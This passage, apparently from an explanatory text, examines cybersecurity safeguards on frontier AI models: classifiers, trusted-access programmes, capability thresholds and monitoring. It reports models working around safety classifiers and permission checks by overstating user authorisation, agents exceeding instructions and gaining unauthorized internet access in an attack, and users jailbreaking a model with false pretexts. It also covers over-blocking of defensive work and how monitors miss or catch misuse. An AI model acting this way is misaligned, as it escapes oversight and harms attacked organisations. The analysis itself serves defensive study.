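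Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

By this standard the Amazon technique would score at or near the bottom, so the scale largely settles the June dispute in Anthropic's favour. That doesn't make the scale wrong. Amazon, whose researchers reported the bypass, is helping to write it, and what attackers can get elsewhere is the right comparison for a government deciding whether to pull a model. But when every developer uses the scale, the least careful one ends up setting the standard, because once it releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models score as less severe. The score also depends on who picks the models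 for comparison and how hard they try to get each one to do the task.

### What changed in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic soon dropped the rule about vulnerabilities that only Fable could find. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, its safeguards matched Fable 5's except that they allowed work on vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. Fable 5.1 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, anyone may use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell software.

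A classifier can apply this rule much more easily, because it can detect which kind of file the user has supplied. The rule also tends to favour defenders, because a software company has its own source code, while someone attacking its product often has only the compiled version. It is still imperfect, because much software is open source and attackers can read that code too.

Test results help explain why Anthropic was willing to let people use Fable 5.1 to search for flaws. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were about equally good at finding flaws in open-source projects, succeeding on 78.7 and 79.4 percent of targets, so blocking Fable 5.1 from finding them would have withheld little that Opus 5 didn't already offer. Mythos 5.1 was much better at exploiting flaws. In the Firefox test, it produced a working exploit in 98 percent of attempts, compared with 52 percent for Opus 5.

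Fable 5.1 has a wider safety margin than Fable 5 because the model is more capable, yet Anthropic reports fewer wrongful blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true if the classifiers have become better at recognising plainly defensive work, such as repairing a known flaw, while remaining strict about doubtful cases. Fable 5.1's classifiers still trigger more often than Opus 5's. They got the maximum score in Anthropic's test of how well they cover the harmful categories, and the company found no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

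AI models, as well as malicious users, sometimes get around classifiers. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and some related behaviour affected fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs. An agent that works around blocks in this way could save an attacker some of the effort of finding a jailbreak.

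The number of blocks fell again with Fable 5.2, released in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1, and about 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity. Penetration testing and exploit writing are still blocked, and blocked security requests still go to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic has newer Opus models.

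Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fewer blocks don't confirm this, because the number would also fall if the classifiers missed more attacks. In the invented example, the classifier blocked 10,980 requests, 990 of them malicious. A 60 percent cut would leave 4,392 blocks. If those still included all 990 malicious requests, wrongful blocks would have fallen from 9,990 to 3,402, a large improvement for defenders with no loss of safety. The malicious share of blocked requests would have risen from 9 percent to about 23 percent.

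### The cost to defenders

Wrongful blocks can leave security flaws unfixed. If Fable 5 hands the penetration test of Harrow's website to Opus 4.8, the tester may miss a flaw that a criminal with a better tool will find. A programmer whose debugging session keeps triggering the classifier may give up on a repair or stop asking the model about security at all. Providers can count blocked requests, but their statistics are unlikely to show either of these losses.

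Over-blocking also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a model can do. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 before its withdrawal, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one software test, ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100 percent. Professional testers couldn't readily tell which of the two models they were measuring.

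The clearest case is Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack. Commercial models refused requests, so the company turned to an open-weight model that it could run itself. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign, so classifiers like Fable 5's are supposed to allow this work. But the record of an attack consists largely of the attacker's commands, and a system trained to recognise such commands can easily misclassify an investigator's requests as an attack.

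Hugging Face had the skill and the computers to run its own model during an emergency, but Harrow Freight, which has one IT manager, probably couldn't do the same.

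## Restricting the strongest capabilities to verified users

A classifier can't tell Harrow Freight's penetration tester from a criminal if both send the same request, but a provider can do better by finding out who is asking. The provider first sets a capability threshold, a predetermined level of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. It then uses trusted access, a procedure that gives verified users the security capabilities that ordinary accounts don't get.

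### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm, has two thresholds for cybersecurity.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Strong security around the model, safeguards against misuse before outside release, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, and work on better cyberdefence |
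| Critical | It can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, or "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from just a "high level desired goal" | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

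A hardened target is one whose owner has added defences beyond the usual ones. OpenAI's High and Critical levels roughly match the two sides of the dispute over whether AI creates a new kind of threat. A High model makes existing attacks cheaper and more numerous, as Lim thinks AI does. OpenAI reserves Critical for a danger "with no ready precedent".

OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The theft of Harrow's customer list falls far below that threshold, so any protection the safeguards give Harrow is mostly a side effect.

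The people who apply the thresholds all work for OpenAI or sit on its board. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a person they name makes the decision, and can do so without the group's involvement. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

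The framework lists three claims that OpenAI can use to show that it has controlled misuse: that users can't get the dangerous capability out of the model, that monitors will catch them before they do too much harm, or that the people with access won't use it to cause severe harm. Trusted access depends on the third claim, which is the hardest to test in a laboratory because it is about people.

### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

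In a hacking exercise, GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI then began planning as if every new model might reach its High level of cybersecurity risk. The first model reached that level on February 5, 2026, and OpenAI began a trial of Trusted Access for Cyber at the same time, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*.

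About six months later, on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating, the next level up, for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools.

OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run on August 28, confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later.

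The most telling evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. In one test, Astra had to break out of a widely used web browser and run commands on the computer running it. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In another test, it took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, using a previously unknown flaw.

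The results from Irregular, the outside tester, are less clear-cut. OpenAI reports that Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges. The evidence for zero-days is therefore strong, but the claim about "many" hardened systems depends more on judgement. Given this doubt, OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, which seems right because rating the model too late could do much more damage than rating it too early.

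It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own policy. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on August 18, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and two weeks later it rated Astra by the 2025 definition. Development of the model had slowed but not stopped, as smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI described what a Critical model's safeguards must achieve in the same announcement where it judged Astra's sufficient, so nobody outside the company could compare them with a standard published beforehand. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected that the policy rarely specifies how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

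OpenAI released Astra in stages. Everyone could use it for defensive tasks such as code review, but exploit creation stayed blocked (Android Central, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*). OpenAI first gave the advanced capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to users in Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its trusted-access programme.

The tiers greatly affect what the model will do. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for demonstration exploits with its standard safeguards and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on an organisation, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 percent. But at the end of November, most Blue users were still getting Astra with its standard safeguards, because OpenAI gave them the Blue version only if their organisation was also approved for the higher tier, Daybreak Red. The newer GPT-6.2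 Astra requires Red in every case.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic relies less on a published threshold for cyber capability. The 2025 version of its policy listed cyber operations as a subject to investigate but set no threshold for them. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, centers largely on risk reports that the company writes about its models, and it provides for outside reviewers. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it justified the decision by citing the thousands of serious vulnerabilities the model had found, including some in every major operating system and browser.

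Google DeepMind sets thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the cyber level when it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional harm. DeepMind also uses early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches that level.

An uplift-based threshold shifts when competitors release similar models, as a jailbreak's severity score does. OpenAI's Critical threshold depends only on what the model can do, so evaluators can test for it without estimating what attackers can get elsewhere. Anthropic's approach can respond to a danger that nobody had specified in advance, as it did with Mythos Preview, but it gives outsiders fewer commitments to hold the company to.

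### Applying for trusted access

Suppose Harrow's penetration tester runs a three-person firm and wants to use the strongest models. OpenAI now calls its programme for verified users Daybreak, and Anthropic's is called the Cyber Verification Program.

An administrator applies once for the whole firm and describes its work. In its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic asks testing firms to submit their own applications rather than apply through their clients.

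To verify identity, Anthropic asks for the firm's legal name, address and registration number. The person applying needs an original passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. For individuals, OpenAI, with help from the verification company Persona, checks a government ID and other signals such as the condition of the user's device (Biometric Update, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*).

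OpenAI considers the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last factor is weak evidence of an applicant's honesty, and it probably favours large organisations. Anthropic publishes a list of acceptable evidence. For its middle tier, a testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A small firm without either must be at least a year old, describe its services publicly, employ two testers with offensive-security certificates, and supply a recent contract, report or client reference.

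**Tier.** The provider then decides how much to unlock.

| Programme and tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Confirming vulnerabilities, malware analysis, incident response | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised attack tests, controlled vulnerability research | Organisations |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
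| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, with up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids | Organisations, with up to 25 users |

The tester needs Red Team Access from Anthropic, and then a separate approval to work for clients. Harrow may receive the finished report but may not prompt the model. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. OpenAI also has a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, for which users need approval on top of Red.

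A criminal who took over a verified tester's account would gain the tester's access. Since October 1, 2026, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a physical security key, a small device that holds a secret nobody can copy from it. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. For its Red Team tier, Anthropic requires firms to use phishing-resistant logins and devices they control, limit outgoing network traffic, and run background checks on staff. Firms attest that they do this, so Anthropic partly takes their word for it.

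**Use and withdrawal.** On most of Anthropic's business products, approval takes effect only when an administrator assigns it to particular people or projects. OpenAI's switch is off by default, so ordinary work keeps the usual safeguards. Anthropic also forbids some acts in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees policy violations. Individual members of Daybreak who remove their security key can lose approval and then have to verify their identity again.

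### What verification can establish

A successful check connects an account to a real person or company. This makes bans more effective because the person can't register again under an invented name. It also gives investigators someone to question and makes the threat of punishment more credible. GTG-1002's operators only had to tell Claude that they worked for security firms. Under trusted access, they would have had to present a firm with a registration number and evidence of past work.

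This verification would stop many opportunists but not every intelligence service. With a year to prepare, a government could set up a real testing company, hire certified staff and serve a few honest clients. Anthropic takes some account of this. An earlier version of its programme page lists as one ground for refusing an applicant the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the applicant to hand over its access.

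Verification also can't establish what a user will do later. An honest tester may fall into debt and misuse their access, or attack a system that their contract doesn't cover. A professional background does not rule out malicious intent either, since one of the Changsha students had interned at a security company.

Approving an organisation means trusting everyone it lets in. Suppose 200 organisations each have 25 approved users, 5,000 people in all, and one person in 10,000 would misuse the model. The chance that at least one of the 5,000 would do so is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39 percent. At the same rate, a provider that expanded access to a million people should expect about 100 who would misuse it. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, but the expected number of misusers grows with the programme even if the checks stay equally good.

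OpenAI's analysis of the threats to Astra includes hijacked trusted accounts and users who go beyond what they were approved to do. OpenAI also had to remove some individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process.

None of these checks makes an agent-initiated attack less likely. An honest tester's agent can still access a supplier's server it wasn't meant to, and it faces fewer blocks than an ordinary customer's agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI itself, so identity checks would not have stopped them. Trusted access therefore guards against malicious users, and providers have to control trusted users' agents by other means.

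### Project Glasswing and the head start

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview before it had a formal tier system. On April 7, 2026, it announced *Project Glasswing* (2026) with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

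The argument for giving defenders access first is that the vulnerabilities already exist. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If maintainers learn of such a flaw first, they can fix it before an attacker uses it. Everyone who installs the patch benefits, including companies without access to the model, so Microsoft's access to Mythos could make Harrow safer.

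The advantage lasts only until attackers have a similar model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By that date, about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

Anthropic now considers the bottleneck to be confirming, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that attackers using AI would probably overwhelm defenders in the near term because defenders could not patch flaws fast enough. A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so if Microsoft finds a flaw early, releasing the patch may leave Harrow exposed until Harrow's next weekly update.

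These limits weaken the argument for a head start but don't defeat it. Keeping the model from defenders would not have slowed the attackers' own progress, and each flaw that partners repaired is one fewer for the next capable model to find. However, the number of flaws that users have patched would be a much better measure of success than the number found.

Anthropic has since found a way to share some of the benefit without giving customers direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run the model in the background and return only a list of flaws or a suggested patch, and customers cannot ask for an exploit. These tools suit defenders who want a repair, though a list of flaws in open-source code could also help an attacker target other systems that run it.

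### Who gets left out

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Access to a model has become a competitive advantage in security work, and the companies that sell the models decide who gets it. Selective access also lets them earn money from a capability they consider too dangerous for general sale. OpenAI still has this commercial interest, even though signing a contract with it doesn't guarantee access.

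The early lists favoured large institutions. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI named 17 companies that had joined its programme by April, eight of them banks or investment firms. It also committed $10 million in credits, partly for smaller security teams. Anthropic's expansion in June brought Glasswing to around 200 organisations, at most about 0.1% of the "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers that the company estimated would need such capabilities.

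Independent researchers are better off than they were in April, since both companies now accept individuals in their lower tiers. But individuals cannot apply for the tiers that cover full penetration testing, however skilled they are. Small testing firms can, if they can afford the security controls and produce the evidence. Shutting out these firms would hurt companies like Harrow most. Harrow will get patches from large software makers anyway, but no Glasswing partner is likely to examine the code a contractor wrote specially for its website, which leaves that work to Harrow or its tester.

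Defenders abroad may be excluded because of where they are. According to 9to5Mac (2026), Glasswing's new members came from more than 15 countries and reportedly included Samsung and NATO. Daybreak, however, is not available everywhere, and OpenAI is adding limits for places it considers high-risk. A hospital's security team in such a country may be honest and still be refused access because the provider distrusts the country's government. That caution is reasonable from the provider's side, but the hospital runs much of the same software as everyone else and faces the same attackers.

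Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be best suited to run large security projects like Glasswing. If that body also chose who could join the projects, it would address the conflict of interest better than any change to the application form. The companies still make that choice, with growing involvement from one government.

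### The US government's part

The US government influences access at several points, including by testing some models before or around their release. In April, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a specialised security model, to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and to the UK's AI Security Institute so they could examine its abilities and safeguards. In August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies on testing Astra.

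In June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, hours after Anthropic announced the expansion of Glasswing. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it created no licensing requirement. The government's approach has looked less voluntary in practice. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) cites the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and OpenAI's decision to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

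The US government also helps choose users. Anthropic expanded Glasswing after working with US officials, and on October 6 it began moving the project's members into its Specialized Access tier. It reviews every new application for that tier "in collaboration with the US government" and sets no target for how long reviews take.

US officials may know things about an applicant that a company can't, such as whether a testing firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service. They can also judge which power grids and payment systems most need protection. But the same government runs hacking operations, so it has an interest in some vulnerabilities staying unfixed. If a foreign utility applies for Specialized Access, a US review could determine how well it can test its own defences.

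Outsiders can't easily judge how the government uses this influence. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Harrow's tester can at least read Anthropic's list of acceptable evidence and try again seven days after a refusal.

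## Monitoring use and closing accounts

Identity checks can't show what a user will do after approval. Providers therefore record how people use their models and search the records for signs of an attack, so that they can close the accounts behind it.

### Attacks made of harmless-looking requests

A system that checks each request separately can miss an attack whose steps all look harmless. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives the example of an agent that installs a software package, looks up a credential and sends a request to an outside server. The agent that repairs Harrow Freight's backups might do all three as routine work. The same steps would be theft if the credential belonged to another company and the request sent out a copy of that company's database.

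GTG-1002 took advantage of this by giving each copy of Claude a small task without the context. Anthropic found that the Changsha group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so its agents could resume a half-finished campaign in a new session. A system that checked only the new session might find nothing more suspicious than an agent logging in with a password it already had.

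Attacks are easier to spot when a provider combines several signals. Suppose a provider looks for four signs of an intrusion: scanning an outside network, guessing passwords, logging in with a newly found credential and copying a whole database. Each sign appears in 2 percent of honest accounts in a given month (an invented figure). With a million honest accounts, any one sign would flag 20,000 of them, too many to investigate. If the signs were independent, all four would appear together in only about one honest account in 6 million (0.02 to the fourth power), so the provider would probably have no false alarms.

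The signs aren't independent, though, because penetration testers show all four in their normal work. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a tester, the provider gets about 1,000 flagged accounts, with the criminals among them. Combining signals can separate an intrusion from ordinary programming, but it can't show whether the target's owner agreed to it, so somebody has to find that out.

### From stored records to a closed account

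Monitoring starts with storing conversations, because a provider can't compare a new request with earlier ones it has deleted. Anthropic began keeping conversations for 30 days when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and then discarding it isn't enough.

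Automated systems search the stored records for signs of misuse. One sign is a pace that no person could keep up, such as GTG-1002's several requests per second. Another is a sudden change in the kind of work a customer's account is used for, which may mean that someone has stolen its credentials.

People take over when a pattern looks serious. At Anthropic, the Threat Intelligence team does this work. It used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the GTG-1002 case. Investigators try to work out who is behind an account, what other accounts that person uses and who the victims are. Small technical details can connect activities that look separate. In an investigation of political propaganda, Anthropic traced about 70 seemingly independent news websites to a single account because the sites used the same hosting. Outside tips also help. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation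 in the Central African Republic after hearing from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project.

A provider that finds an attacker's account has to decide when to close it. Closing it early stops the attack but alerts the attacker, and investigators may lose the chance to find the attacker's other accounts. Waiting gives the attacker more time to steal. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, while it was still mapping the campaign.

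The provider then warns people who can act on what it has learned. Anthropic notified organisations targeted by GTG-1002 and worked with the authorities. In its September 2026 collection of cases, it also published internet addresses and domains that attackers had used, which other defenders can look for in their own records. A warning can help even after a theft. If Harrow learns in the evening that someone copied its passwords that morning, it may be able to replace them before the thief sells them.

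Investigators also use what they learn to improve the automated systems. After GTG-1002, Anthropic developed better classifiers for malicious activity, and after banning the Changsha group it added monitoring for related activity. These changes work best against people who return and use the same methods. An attacker can change methods, as the Russian spies did when their agents rebuilt detected malware, but new methods are harder to test against a provider's monitoring. The spies could test new malware against a security product before using it, whereas each test of a provider's detection rules risks an account and may not reveal which rule caught the attacker.

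### How long the campaigns lasted

After detecting the group GTG-1002, Anthropic spent ten days mapping its campaign and closing accounts. Those ten days don't show how long the group had been active before Anthropic detected it.

The cases Anthropic published in September 2026 give a better idea of how long misuse can continue. Attackers linked to ShinyHunters stole an AI access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain. A French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause, used stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against a list of 42 organisations and broke into at least 14 of them. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, reusing one successful method with small changes.

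These figures measure how long the activity lasted, which may differ from how long Anthropic took to notice it. A key can also stop working because its owner replaces it. Anthropic eventually disrupted all of these operations, but the collection includes only operations it found, so nobody can use the collection to calculate how many others went undetected.

Even so, the attacks were much faster. Some break-ins in the same collection took two to three hours.

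### A three-hour intrusion and a daily review

Suppose a criminal's agent needs three hours to get from one stolen credential to full control of Harrow's systems, and the provider reviews accounts once a day, at midnight. If the attack starts at nine in the morning, the criminal has control by noon, and the provider notices and closes the account twelve hours later. The review can interrupt only attacks that start after nine in the evening, which is one in eight if attacks start at random times.

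Closing the account does much more to protect the companies the agent would have attacked next. If the agent attacks one company after another without a break, it completes five break-ins by midnight and would complete 168 over three weeks. Catching the agent in a review on the first night and closing the account therefore prevents 163 break-ins.

This result assumes that the criminal attacks one company at a time, but agents can work in parallel. With 50 of them, the criminal would control 50 companies by noon and 250 by midnight. The daily review would still prevent most of the damage that three weeks of work could do, but it would come too late to protect those 250 companies.

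It also assumes that the criminal stays away after the ban. Suppose opening a new account takes an hour, and each new account lasts until the following midnight. The criminal then loses one hour in every 24 and completes seven break-ins a day instead of eight, so a ban alone achieves very little. Bans are more effective if identity checks make new accounts hard to get, or if the provider has learned to recognise the criminal's habits. If the provider closes the second account within an hour, the criminal can't complete a break-in with it.

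The provider could also review every account each hour and interrupt any three-hour attack it recognised. But after an hour an attacker's agent may only have scanned some machines and tried a few logins, much as an honest tester's agent would. Reviewing sooner gives the provider less evidence, so it either misses more attacks or interrupts more honest work.

### Stopping an action as it happens

A monitor can protect the first victim only if it runs while the agent is working. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that such a monitor can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review when it detects concerning behaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly use a second language model as the monitor. This second model reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action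 before it does harm.

In the attack on Harrow, the agent might output an instruction to copy the customer database. The harness would hold the instruction while the monitor compared it with the agent's earlier actions. If the monitor found nothing wrong, the harness would run the instruction. Otherwise, it would stop the agent and alert someone. Even if the monitor had missed the scanning and the first login, it could still protect Harrow's data by detecting the theft before the copying began.

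Every action has to wait for the second model, which also costs money to run. Mistakes also add up over a long task. If the monitor wrongly blocks one harmless action in 1,000, an agent that takes 2,000 actions overnight will stop about twice for no reason. Harrow's IT manager may then find in the morning that the backup is still broken.

A less demanding arrangement lets the agent continue while a monitor checks its activity and alerts staff. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that the company uses in its own research. For the most severe alerts, the staff on call must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If an alarm went off one hour into the attack on Harrow, this rule would stop the agent no later than 90 minutes into the attack, halfway to full control. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to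 shut down the activity automatically.

The rule treats a doubtful alarm as real. This is sensible for a company's own experiments, where a mistaken pause only causes a delay. But a provider that applied the rule to customers could stop a hospital's agent in the middle of urgent work.

### Monitoring for misaligned actions

OpenAI introduced the 30-minute rule after the attack on Hugging Face. It already had monitors that read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. These monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the hacking tests in which the attack began.

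OpenAI found that if its current monitoring had been running on those tests, the security team would have had more than a day's warning of the breach. A 30-minute limit would then have left plenty of time to stop the agents.

That finding benefits from hindsight, because during the investigation OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the attack. A monitor tuned this way should find that attack fairly easily. The test is good evidence that the agents' reasoning contained clear warnings, but weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind of misbehaviour in time.

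An alarm also has to reach someone who will act on it. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board and gaining unauthorized internet access. The leaders who dealt with the service failure in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, including the alert of June 27, after which staff let the test continue. For a failure like the one in June, clear rules for responding to warnings matter more than a better monitor. OpenAI is now setting clearer rules for when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

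OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. With GPT-6 Astra, it extended its monitoring for misaligned actions to all use with tools outside the company, which it says takes significant computing power. Complete coverage is useful because serious failures are rare, and a monitor that read a random 1 percent of tasks would miss 99 percent of those failures. OpenAI still regards training the model to behave well as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

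According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), newer models' reasoning is becoming a less dependable signal for monitors.

### Privacy and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Many customers have good reasons not to let a provider store their conversations. A law firm's agent may read privileged documents, and a bank's may handle information that only certain employees can see. Such companies often prefer zero data retention, under which the provider analyses prompts and responses and then discards them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 conflicted with that preference. Customers who accepted the rule would have had to treat Anthropic as another company trusted with their data, and so notify their own customers and update contracts.

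Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is Anthropic's system for monitoring use without retaining customers' data. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers, announced it on September 1 and opened a public beta on November 23. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), customers keep the conversations in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys, and Anthropic keeps no copy after transferring them. Automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for patterns across requests, such as signs of a stolen credential or attempts to develop hacking tools. They also look for agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database.

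When the system flags a conversation, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains none of the prompts or responses. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the customer's security team then reviews the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read those conversations. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service get the same monitoring, but Amazon or Google runs it.

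This arrangement suits a bank whose credentials have been stolen or whose agent is misbehaving, because the bank wants to know and has people who can respond. It works poorly if the customer is the attacker. A front company set up by an intelligence service would receive the alert about its own attack and could report that everything was fine. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible organisations, which reduces this risk, and its classifiers can still block individual requests. But its investigators can't read the conversations to check the customer's explanation.

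Anthropic also gives up some opportunity to learn, because it doesn't use these conversations to train its models or classifiers. Discovering a new attack method at one bank may therefore do less to protect others. How much less depends on how fully customers report what they find.

The customer also has to respond quickly. Help Net Security points out that a regulated firm must now staff the alert queue itself. A large bank has people on duty at night, but a company like Harrow has one IT manager, who might open the alert seven hours after a three-hour break-in began. Harrow may never face this problem, because the June retention policy still applies to customers without an enterprise contract who use Anthropic's strongest models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. These customers get less privacy, but Anthropic keeps the records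 its investigators need.

The transition weakened the monitoring for a while. From September 1 until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. The new system's beta opened nearly twelve weeks after September 1. The older safeguards for such customers screened requests one at a time, which Anthropic had called insufficient against the most sophisticated misuse. Commercial pressure probably played a part, since PYMNTS notes that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and that the company was preparing to go public. OpenAI faces similar pressure and introduced a comparable policy in August, according to The Stack.

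### Who will help to stop the agent

The evidence a monitor can use depends partly on whether the attack is the user's idea or the agent's. A malicious user hides the purpose behind a false story in the prompt, and if the model believes it, its reasoning will look innocent too. A monitor reading Claude's reasoning during the GTG-1002 campaign might have seen only what looked like diligent security testing. The pace of the requests and the connections between accounts were harder to disguise. At OpenAI, by contrast, the instructions were honest and many agents wrote that they were going beyond them, so a monitor had clear evidence to detect.

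Misuse and misalignment also differ after detection. A banned criminal can open another account and try to look like a new customer. The honest operator of a misaligned agent will usually switch it off, hand over its records and help find out what it affected. OpenAI, for example, locked away the model mainly responsible for the July attack. But a company that fears a lawsuit may hesitate to report that its agent broke into someone else's server.

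Closing the account also doesn't fix misalignment, because the same model serves thousands of other customers and may misbehave for them too. The developer has to retrain the model or change its safeguards. If an outsider has hijacked a customer's agent, closing the account only punishes the customer, who is the victim of the attack.

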